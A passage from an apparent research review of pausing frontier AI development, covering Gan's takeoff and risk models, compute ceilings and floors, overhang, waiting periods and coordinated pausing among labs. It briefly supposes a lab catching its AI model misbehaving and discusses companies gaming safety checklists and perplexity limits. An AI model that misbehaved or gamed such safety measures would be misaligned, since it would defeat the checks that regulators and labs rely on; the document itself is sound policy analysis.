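This is a generous minimum, because it ignores step hazard and leaves no compute for building the final model.

Gan combines the ceiling with a deadline, which requires every capability level to arrive no more than 12 months after its full-speed date. The deadline represents the lead over a rival, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Takeoff can therefore last at most 30 months. At productivity a, complying with the ceiling takes at least 17.2/a months, which exceeds 30 if a is below 0.57. At half the fitted productivity, for example, it takes at least 34 months. Pausing earlier or later, or slowing down gradually, can't solve this because none of these produces knowledge faster than the maximum rate.

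The figure of 0.57 depends on the ceiling as well as on safety research. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent and the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492, Gan's formula would require a productivity of only about 0.35.

Gan also gives a plan that does keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. The lab spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at a productivity of 0.69 and 2 percent at 1. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least 1, the lab can shorten the initial year of safety research to 7.5 months, which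 reduces customers' loss to 4.1 percent. Nobody has shown whether any plan works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

The plan also assumes that lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value during takeoff, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07.

A lab can build some of this knowledge without a pause. The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that moves compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, without taking any from capability research. In the model, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent with no delay to any capability, and customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during takeoff. By itself, this reduces the risk far less than a year's pause would, but a lab that did it would enter any later pause with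 a higher S.

### If safety research is weaker than expected

A ceiling makes the length of the delay depend on productivity. With fixed shares of compute, the risk depends on productivity instead, and the dates are fixed because the equation for capability doesn't contain S. Gan compares the ceiling with floors that reserve 25 percent of compute for safety research and leave 7.7 percent for capability research. Both rules use 12 months of lead at the fitted productivity.

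| Productivity | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under compute floors | Risk under compute floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16.4% |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 81.6% | 12 months | 40.3% |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 95.1% | 12 months | 59.7% |

The comparison rescales the hazards so that full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every row. With weak safety research, the ceiling is worse than having no rule. At a productivity of 0.25, for example, the lab stays at the ceiling for about 57 months at a monthly hazard of 0.0492, which gives a total hazard of 2.8.

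Part of this result depends on rescaling the hazards. If they instead stay fixed while productivity falls, full speed becomes more dangerous too. At half productivity, the ceiling lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent, but the delay is even longer, at 33 months. At a quarter productivity, the delay is 76 months. The lab misses the 12-month deadline with or without the rescaling.

Fixed shares can also backfire. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at each level of capability without learning anything. The ceiling does slightly better than the floors in a version where safety research becomes more productive as compute grows, because late delays are then more useful. But across Gan's ten versions of the safety technology, the floors always lower the risk, by 15 to 71 points, while the ceiling's effect ranges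 from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall.

### The value of a month's pause

Gan gives a short formula for whether pausing now would lower the risk:

value of a month = mA − w

- m is the safety knowledge gained in a month of the pause.
- A is all the hazard still ahead if the lab carries on. Extra knowledge removes about a fraction m of it, so mA is the benefit.
- w is the state hazard of the current model, with the protection the lab already has. It is the danger of standing still for a month.

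The formula assumes that after the pause the lab continues along the same path at the same pace. At the start of the 18-month scenario, A is 1.386 and m is 0.086 at the usual safety effort, so a one-month pause removes 0.119 of hazard and adds only 0.002. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. Gan's equations give the following values at later dates.

| Month | Capability F | Benefit of learning (mA) | Danger of waiting (w) | Value of a month |
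|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value turns negative at month 15.9, even though about two thirds of the scenario's danger is still ahead. By then, the current model is so dangerous to operate that a month of waiting adds more risk than a month of learning removes. If the pause moves research compute to safety, the value stays positive until month 16.7. If all compute goes to customers, it turns negative at month 14.8.

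This makes test errors more serious than they looked. In the earlier example with a bias of −0.15, 83 percent of runs paused in month 17. According to this formula, a pause that late raises the risk even if the freed compute goes to safety research.

The conclusion depends heavily on w, and the model may understate the value of late pauses. It assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard and that a paused lab keeps operating its latest AI model. A lab that caught its AI model misbehaving could withdraw it from use, as the AI Futures Project would want. Lowering h during the pause represents this and makes late pauses worthwhile again.

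### When a later pause is better

In the basic scenario, an early pause always beats a later one of the same length. A 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety and the original path resumed afterward, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting could still make sense because better models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. But everything the lab does before the pause lacks the extra protection.

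Gan tests both reasons for waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the course of takeoff, the best start is still month 0. If instead half of the knowledge goes out of date, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain is negligible. With both changes, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the pause leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. So even on assumptions that favor waiting, the benefit is modest in an 18-month takeoff.

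A ceiling can force a pause to start later than the risk alone would justify. With both changes and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only 12-month pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply with the ceiling. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and by month 15.8 the lab has reached the ceiling.

### Risk alone may never end a pause

In the formula for the value of a month, new knowledge gained during a pause lowers the hazard ahead and the danger of waiting by the same percentage. So if mA is larger than w on the first day, it is still larger a year later. Gan proves that, if only the risk matters, the best choice is either no pause or the longest one the deadline allows.

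This follows from the assumption that a lab keeps learning at the same rate. If learning slows, the pause should end when m falls below w/A. At F = 0.5 in the 18-month scenario, w/A is about 0.05, so the lab should resume once a month of research removes less than about 5 percent of later hazard. For a pause at the start of takeoff, the threshold is 0.2 percent.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that AI poses no hazard below a capability threshold, which rises at a constant speed. In its model of two competing firms, under some conditions the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either the threshold or the rival catches up. With no rival, the wait is that distance divided by the threshold's speed. For example, a lab 0.1 above a threshold that rises by 0.02 a month would wait five months. This gives the pause a much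 clearer end than Gan's model does, but it depends on the assumption that the danger is zero below the threshold.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Harms outside the hazard equation can also be a reason to end a pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts the people who die of disease and aging while the world waits for an AI that might cure them. It considers only people alive today, and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because their risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Under those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent.

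A delay is still worthwhile if it makes the launch safer quickly enough. Binder (2021) had already found, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that it is best to wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background risk of dying. With Bostrom's life expectancies, no discounting of the future, and a launch risk that starts at 50 percent, the best delay grows as safety progress slows, until progress is too slow to justify waiting. The best delay is about 1.7 years if safety work cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, 3.9 years at 50 percent, and 9.4 years at 10 percent. At 1 percent, it is zero, because more people would die waiting than the extra safety would save.

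Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after researchers have an AI system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the real system. A few weeks or months of very rapid gains would be followed by about a year of fast progress, then much slower work. Under these assumptions, the best plan for a wide range of starting risks is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Unlike the pauses in Gan's model, this one delays the use of a system that already exists.

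The paper also includes a resumption rule based on imperfect tests. The decision-maker initially considers seven risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. A new test follows each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with risk r fails with probability r. If we ignore the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50 to 20 percent, and a second lowers it to 12 percent. The best policy launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. But the tests can't distinguish fairly safe systems from very safe ones. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time.

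The most important objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports giving the world the option to slow down and calls ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission". Carlsmith wrote the essay in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, goes further and calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a note on the online version of the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that a full answer would have to account for other important factors.

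Carlsmith weighs delay against two background risks: about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes might be 0.1 percent a year. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start of takeoff that moves research compute to safety would meet the stricter 1-point threshold for about two and a half years, provided learning doesn't slow down, but a rival a year behind would catch up well before then.

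### Adaptive speed limits

A regulator also has to decide what kind of rule to impose on a company that knows more about its technology than the regulator does and may care less about the harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this problem for a technology that is either good or dangerous and that nobody can scale back once it has spread. People learn which it is by using it more widely and by letting time pass, and only the second kind of learning continues during a pause.

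They propose an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator sets a cap in each period on how far the technology may go. The company pays nothing if it stays below the cap, and it may not exceed it. To set the cap, the regulator works out what it would do with its own information if it controlled the technology directly. The cap rises faster after good news and can stay where it is after bad news, which amounts to a pause.

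Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including a tax, gives a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive limit. In the worst case, the company has no extra information and goes right up to the cap, which produces the outcome the regulator would have chosen. A company that stays below the cap does so to be able to respond to bad news, and this caution never leaves the public worse off on average. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A fixed-length pause doesn't have that property, because evidence that arrives halfway through may make the regulator want to end or extend it.

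The theorem doesn't show that Gan's ceiling controller is the best speed limit, because the controller sets speed using a fixed monthly ceiling, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo derive their cap by weighing all future benefits and harms. They also don't calculate a cap for AI. Their result covers technologies that become safer with time, for example through safety research, but the regulator then needs to know how quickly they become safer, which is the same unknown productivity that determines the results in Gan's model.

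### Time, checklist or estimated hazard

A simulated pause can end after a set time, when the lab completes a checklist of safeguards, or when the estimated hazard is low enough. Suppose, for example, that a pause begins at F = 0.5 in the 18-month scenario and moves research compute to safety. The regulator wants research to resume only once the state hazard of the next model, at F = 0.75, is below 0.0492 per month. In Gan's equations with the hazards fixed, this takes eight months at the fitted productivity. The table compares a pause that lasts until the hazard is low enough with one that always lasts eight months.

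| Productivity | Length of pause if the hazard decides | Chance of catastrophe during that pause | Next model's monthly state hazard after a fixed eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 months | Under 1% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 8 months | 20% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 23 months | 62% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 53 months | 94% | 0.40 |

A fixed time is the easiest condition to enforce, and rivals know in advance when the pause will end. But it is right for only one level of research productivity. If research is half as productive as expected, the lab resumes at about four times the intended hazard, and if it is twice as productive, the lab waits more than seven months longer than necessary.

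A rule based on the hazard adjusts to productivity, but its long pauses are dangerous if the lab keeps the F = 0.5 model in use, so the lab should also withdraw that model or restrict its use. At the fitted productivity, estimating the hazard at half its true value would end the pause 3.7 months early, and estimating it at a tenth would end the pause immediately.

A checklist does not require estimating a probability. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) includes conditions of this kind on weapons advice and theft, and an outside team can check each one. But a lab may learn to pass the checks without becoming equally safe. In the example, if progress on the checklist looks twice as fast as the real growth of S, the lab passes after four months and the next model's hazard is 0.10, twice the intended level.

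The list also has to change as capability rises. Carlsmith argues against treating a single pause as a permanent solution and prefers standards that apply again at each new capability level, as in a responsible scaling policy. Those standards should account for the downsides of further delay. Carlsmith warns that demanding a formal proof of safety or a near-complete consensus could prolong a pause after its downsides outweigh its benefits.

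A simulation can reasonably require both a completed checklist and a low estimated hazard before a pause ends, with a time limit equal to the lab's lead. The time limit can end a pause before the lab meets those conditions. With a 12-month limit and half the fitted productivity, the lab in the example resumes when the next model's hazard is still 0.14 a month, nearly three times the target. The program should record which condition ended each pause, so that runs that met the safety conditions can be distinguished from runs that reached the time limit.

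## Simulated delay: how far a pause sets back later milestones

A 12-month pause usually delays the end of takeoff by less than 12 months. Compute keeps growing while research is stopped, so the lab restarts with more compute and makes up some of the lost time.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two limiting cases. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-month pause delays every later milestone by three months. In the second, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab returns to that curve once the pause ends, so later milestones aren't delayed. AI Impacts expects the actual delay to fall somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

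A model trained in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, might have been nearly as good as GPT-4 or much weaker. If it would have been nearly as good, then compute accounts for most of a model's capability, and a paused lab with enough chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, the lab also needs the algorithms and experience it missed during the pause.

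### How much time the lab makes up

Gan's formula gives an intermediate case. Compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so compute growth alone doubles research speed every 12 months. A lab that pauses for the first year of takeoff misses a year of research at the low starting speed. It makes up that research at the end, when it has eight times as much compute and does the same work nearly three times as fast.

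For the 18-month scenario, the formula simplifies to

delay = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(p/12) − 1) × 2^(−r/12)]

- p is the length of the pause in months.
- r is the number of months that the lab would still have needed, at full speed, to reach the milestone.

For a 12-month pause at the start, p is 12 and r is 18. The bracket is then 1.354 and the delay is 5.2 months, the figure Gan reports. In the two limiting cases, the delay equals the pause when r is zero and shrinks toward zero as r grows.

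The table applies the same formula to other pauses. Only the 5.2-month figure appears in the paper.

| Capability when the pause begins | Delay from a 3-month pause | Delay from a 6-month pause | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0 | 1.1 months | 2.4 months | 5.2 months |
| F = 0.25 | 2.1 months | 4.2 months | 8.9 months |
| F = 0.50 | 2.6 months | 5.2 months | 10.6 months |
| F = 0.75 | 2.8 months | 5.7 months | 11.5 months |

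A pause triggered at F = 0.5 delays the end of takeoff more than twice as much as an equally long pause at the start, because the lab has only three months of full-speed work left in which to catch up. In the 36-month takeoff the lab has much more time to catch up, so a 12-month pause at the start delays the end by only 2.0 months.

The delay also differs between milestones. After a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month scenario, the first small advance comes 12 months late, F = 0.25 comes 7.4 months late and F = 0.5 comes 6.1 months late. A rival a year behind could catch up as the pause ends, even though the leader finishes takeoff only 5.2 months late. A simulation should therefore report the delay at several capability levels.

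The term for AI's help with research, φ(F), doesn't appear in the formula. A paused lab's models don't improve, so at each level of capability the lab later gets the same help it would have had without the pause, and only the extra compute lets it catch up.

### What could change the estimate

The delay depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, and takeoff without a pause still lasted 18 months, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end of takeoff by 7.6 months. If the lab's compute stopped growing during the pause and then resumed its usual growth, the delay would be the full 12 months.

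AI Impacts gives several reasons why a pause might slow the growth of compute. New models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for chips, and they help a lab recruit and keep researchers. A very large training run also goes better if the lab has recently done a somewhat smaller one. Gan's formula leaves out all these effects, so it may overstate how quickly a lab catches up.

However, the formula assumes that the pause stops all capability research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* considers a six-month pause of only large training runs. Chip designs and algorithms keep improving, and the next run uses both. The lab then catches up faster than it would with extra chips alone.

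The exponent on compute affects the delay less. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Replacing Gan's exponent of 0.5 with 0.45 increases the delay caused by a 12-month pause at the start from 5.2 months to 5.6.

A regulator could also prevent the catch-up by limiting the share of compute that the lab spends on capability research after the pause. The 5.2-month figure assumes that the lab immediately resumes spending half its compute on this research. After a three-month pause, a limit of 35 percent would give the lab the same research compute at each stage as it would have had without the pause, so every later milestone would come a full three months late. The limit would have to last until the end of takeoff. This is a good reason to include a "resuming" mode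 in the pause rule and to specify how much compute research gets back.

### The compute overhang objection

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and makes progress faster afterward. The usual objection to a pause is that it gives the world more time while AI is weak and less once it is dangerous. In the 18-month scenario, capability normally takes 2.9 months to rise from 0.5 to 1, but only 2.1 months after a 12-month pause at the start.

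*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* develops this objection using a "critical window", the range of capability in which safety work and preparation achieve the most. A pause that ends before the window may add no time inside it, and an overhang can shorten the time there. The essay therefore favors a slowdown that lasts throughout the window. In the same scenario, a three-month pause triggered at F = 0.5 increases the time spent between 0.5 and 1 from 2.9 to 5.5 months, including the pause. If the window is the upper half of the scale, a capability trigger avoids much of this problem.

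The objection is more serious for long pauses. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave large amounts of compute unused for capability research, and that takeoff could be very fast if the agreement collapsed. If labs stop at F = 0 for three years while their compute keeps doubling every six months, they restart with 64 times as much. Gan's equation then gives a whole takeoff of 3.6 months instead of 18, with the upper half taking about 24 days.

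A large overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the limit, and each has more to gain by doing so.

AI Impacts calls the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong". Raising the cost of compute, for example, doesn't leave labs with a stock of unused chips. A limit on training compute leads to a burst of progress only if labs can largely catch up once it suddenly ends or they evade it. Raising the limit gradually avoids a sudden end.

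### Does faster progress afterward add risk?

A faster second half isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan tests the case in which safety research achieves nothing, so a pause can't help by adding safety knowledge. Even then, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent.

The lab spends the pause with its weakest model and then spends less time with each of the stronger ones. Because state hazard accrues with time, this lowers the cumulative hazard. The year of waiting adds 0.028, and the faster progress afterward removes 0.201.

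The benefit disappears if the pause starts late. Starting later changes little about the hazard avoided after the pause, but the model kept running during it is more capable and therefore more dangerous. A 12-month pause leaves the risk unchanged if it begins at month 12.8, when F is about 0.34, and raises the risk if it begins later. The table compares the pauses when safety research achieves nothing. All the risks except the first and the 70 percent are calculated from Gan's equations.

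| Pause | Delay to the end of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% |
| 3 months at F = 0 | 1.1 months | 74% |
| 3 months at F = 0.5 | 2.6 months | 77% |
| 12 months at F = 0 | 5.2 months | 70% |
| 12 months at F = 0.5 | 10.6 months | 83% |

For each pause length in the table, the later start delays milestones more but raises the risk, so delay is a poor measure of safety. Useful safety research, or withdrawing the model during the pause, would improve the results of the late pauses.

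The favorable result for early pauses depends on the assumption that monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, which makes the total step hazard the same at any pace. But a lab in a hurry might test each model less thoroughly or miss warning signs, and the danger could then rise faster than speed does. If monthly step hazard rose with the square of speed, and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the 12-month pause at the start would raise the risk to about 78 percent instead of lowering it to 70 percent. Measuring how the danger of a new model depends on how quickly the lab built it could settle much of the disagreement about overhang, but nobody has done this.

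### Pretraining, all research or only new models

So far, "pause" has meant stopping all capability research. The AI Futures Model's runs from December 2026 cover two narrower restrictions, with very different results.

The first is a delay to pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Anthropic had just postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while its other research continued. Lifland reports that a six-week pretraining delay in the simulation delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

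A rough calculation shows why the delay is so short. Final training runs use about 10 percent of all research compute, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* If that compute sits idle, research runs at 95 percent of its usual speed under Gan's square-root rule. A six-week pause therefore sets research back by about two days. The close agreement with the AI Futures Model may be partly luck, because that model works differently, but most of the research continues in both cases.

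The second restriction is a waiting period before the company may use each new model in its own research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and proposes 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement. Lifland gives median delays for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| What the rule stops | How long it lasts | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
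|---|---|---|---|
| Using each new model for research | 14 days per model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Using each new model for research | 60 to 90 days per model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock ran the same model separately and measured the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new AI model. They are shorter than the total of all the waits because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

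Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice the 37 days in the simulation. Häggström already considers Anthropic's offer far too small.

Gan's equation can represent a waiting period by basing research productivity on the model the lab had when the wait began. In a numerical solution with a two-month wait, capability reaches 0.5 about 1.4 months late and takeoff ends 2.6 months late. With a 14-day wait, takeoff ends about three weeks late. The delay from a recurring wait therefore grows during takeoff, whereas the delay from a single pause shrinks. It grows because the first wait slows research a little, so the next model arrives later and then has to wait too.

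Longer waits cause less delay per month of waiting. In Gan's paper, a 21-month wait causes a 12-month delay. When research is slower, the newest model improves less on the older one, so the company loses less by using the older one. Gould and Bostock's results show the same pattern, with 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for the short wait and 2.1 for the long one.

The AI Futures Project points out that a wait has the most effect when takeoff is fast, because a model a few months old is then much weaker than the newest one. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast can therefore accept the rule and expect to lose little by it. But the rule causes its delay late in takeoff, when current models are most dangerous to operate. In Gan's scenario, the 21-month wait raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

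Lifland's results for the longer wait may overstate the delay a real rule would cause. In the runs, the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, while the proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could also dispute what counts as significant. All the figures are medians of wide distributions.

For comparison, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. This cap is larger in scale than a single pause and stays in force. In Gan's scenario, a similar cap from the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by 7.4 months.

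### Can these models use a capability trigger?

Lifland's runs don't include a pause that begins when a test result crosses a threshold. His post links to an example in the AI Futures Project's online policy explorer, which shows how capability develops under a chosen policy, but it is unclear whether the explorer can trigger a policy at a given capability level.

The "freeze" that elifland and romeo describe depends on capability, since it keeps models above a chosen level out of AI research. But it doesn't stop research and has no condition for lifting it, so it isn't a complete if-then commitment.

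A freeze is easy to add to Gan's equation. Once F passes the chosen level, research productivity stays at its value for that level, while compute keeps growing. The results below are calculated from the equation.

| Highest capability allowed in research | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|
| F = 0 | 12.1 months |
| F = 0.25 | 5.4 months |
| F = 0.50 | 1.7 months |

A permanent freeze at F = 0.5 delays the end of takeoff less than a three-month pause triggered at the same level does, because by then the lab has plenty of compute and fairly capable models to do its research. The AI Futures Project thinks that a single country could hold such a limit constant only if the limit were fairly high, and a freeze at a high limit delays takeoff the least.

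OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to an if-then commitment. Developers would agree not to push perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a set limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. This rule has both a trigger and a resumption condition, but perplexity measures the results of pretraining, not advances made elsewhere.

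Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good but less effective than other proposals. They also warn that companies could game the measure, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. This model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is.

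A modeler can add a trigger to any of these restrictions. Lifland's framework for comparing proposals separates the condition for slowing down from the limits on research inputs. In Gan's equation, a trigger at F = 0.5 could set the research share x to zero, reduce it to 15 percent, or hold back the models that determine φ. The equation has no separate term for pretraining, so simulating a pause in that stage alone requires a more detailed model.

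### Evidence from compute slowdowns

Studies of slower compute growth offer a partial check on these results. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithm quality. Improving algorithms requires experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Since compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve the horizon's growth.

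They apply this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. A lasting limit on compute therefore causes delays that grow over time, as the recurring wait does.

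Under the same equations, algorithms can catch up after a temporary pause in research. If compute keeps growing during the pause, algorithms fall behind the level that compute could support. Improvements are then easier to find, so algorithms advance faster than usual until they return to their old path. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of such a gap closes within months. Their model is therefore close to AI Impacts' second limiting case, as long as the pause doesn't slow the growth of compute.

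But Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute, while Gan's takeoff depends on AI becoming a better researcher, so their forecasts are most useful for the period before AI does much of the research. Their experimental support for the link between compute and the horizon is also limited and comes from two families of models.

A modified version of the AI Futures Model from 2026 covers takeoff itself. It compares two companies whose compute stops growing at the same milestone, one of which also loses 90 percent of its research compute. Takeoff takes that company about six times as long in the median case, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Its progress first slows tenfold and then partly recovers, because a model that is no longer growing as quickly can still benefit from better algorithms.

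Gan's square-root rule gives a 3.2-fold slowdown for the same cut, just outside that interval. The rule may therefore give compute too little weight, which would make its estimate of the delay from a pause too high. Matching the sixfold slowdown requires an exponent of about 0.78 instead of 0.5. With that exponent, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff delays the end by 3.6 months instead of 5.2. The comparison is rough because the sixfold figure describes a lasting cut with no further growth in compute, while a lab coming out of a pause has more compute than before.

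## Models with several developers

The delays in the previous section are for simulations with only one developer of advanced AI. With more than one, the pause rule must also specify whose capability triggers a pause, which developers stop, and what the others do in the meantime.

### Whose capability starts the pause?

In a two-lab version of the 18-month scenario, the follower is three months behind the leader in everything, including compute. The leader reaches F = 0.5 in month 15.1 and pauses for 12 months, when the follower is at 0.30. If the follower keeps going, it catches up in month 18.1 and finishes takeoff in month 21, while the leader is still paused. The frontier (the highest capability any lab has reached) stays flat for only three months. With a single lab, the same pause delayed the end of takeoff by 10.6 months.

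The result changes if the follower obeys a rule too.

| Rule | What the follower does | End of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader pauses | Keeps going | Month 21.0 |
| Each lab pauses when its own capability reaches 0.5 | Keeps going to 0.5, then stops in month 18.1 | Month 28.6 |
| Both labs pause when either reaches 0.5 | Stops at 0.30 in month 15.1 | Month 28.6 |

If each lab pauses only when its own models reach the capability threshold, the follower closes the gap during the leader's pause. If both then resume on the same day, for instance because they share the safety research that ends the pause, the leader loses its lead in capability. If both labs must pause when either reaches the threshold, the leader keeps its lead, but the follower has to stop while its own models are still well below the threshold. A lab outside the agreement causes problems under any of these rules.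 If the outsider is ahead and its capability can trigger the pause, the members stop because of a model they cannot restrain.

The example also assumes that the follower could do all its research without the leader. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that mostly copies. The follower starts six months behind, and each month it closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap by picking up the leader's methods. Its own research is 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. If the leader halts at F = 0, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. After that, it can advance only through its own research. By Gan's equations, it would finish takeoff around month 48 if the leader never restarted, so the leader's pause keeps slowing the frontier long after the follower catches up.

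How much rivals copy therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgments about the size of the lead and the time needed to catch up to infer that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. In a simpler version of the calculation, a four-month lead implies 94 percent and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

A rival can also reverse the effect of a safety rule. Gan's risk ceiling modestly lowers the risk from a single lab, but when a follower is also racing, it raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in takeoff, so the follower, which has no ceiling, has time to reach dangerous levels of capability.

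### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that one developer's failed test should stop the others as well. As a rule for a simulation, their scheme has five steps:

1. Each developer tests its frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
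3. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer that found the danger contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes once the safeguards reach a set safety threshold.

The scheme leaves "similar" undefined, so the modeler has to choose a distance. If it means within 0.1 of the failed model's capability, the follower in the two-lab example continues past 0.30 to 0.40, which it reaches in month 16.8. Step 3 also needs a delay, because the news has to reach the other developers and each then has to decide what to do. They could hear it through a direct message, a public announcement or an auditor who works for several developers.

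Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the other three, developers sign an agreement, a single auditor tests all their models, or the law requires them to test and pause. A modeler can give each version a different probability of compliance. Agreements between competitors may violate antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider one of the main obstacles. Notifying developers through a third party could partly avoid this problem.

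Under this scheme, one developer's false alarm stops everyone with a similar model. If five such developers each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance that all of them have to stop is 23 percent. Lowering that to 5 percent would require a false alarm rate of about 1 percent for each developer. With test noise of 0.1, every trigger would have to be raised by about 0.07.

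The scheme also catches dangers that a developer's own test would miss. Two labs at F = 0.6, with triggers at 0.5 and the same noise, each miss the danger 16 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 2.5 percent of the time. Using a single auditor with one test would remove much of this benefit, because every lab would share the test's bias. A reasonable compromise is for the first developer to stop at once and the others to stop after a second team confirms the result, provided confirmation takes days, not months.

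### Why rivals might keep racing

Even a lab that takes the danger seriously may have reasons not to join a pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose what share of compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

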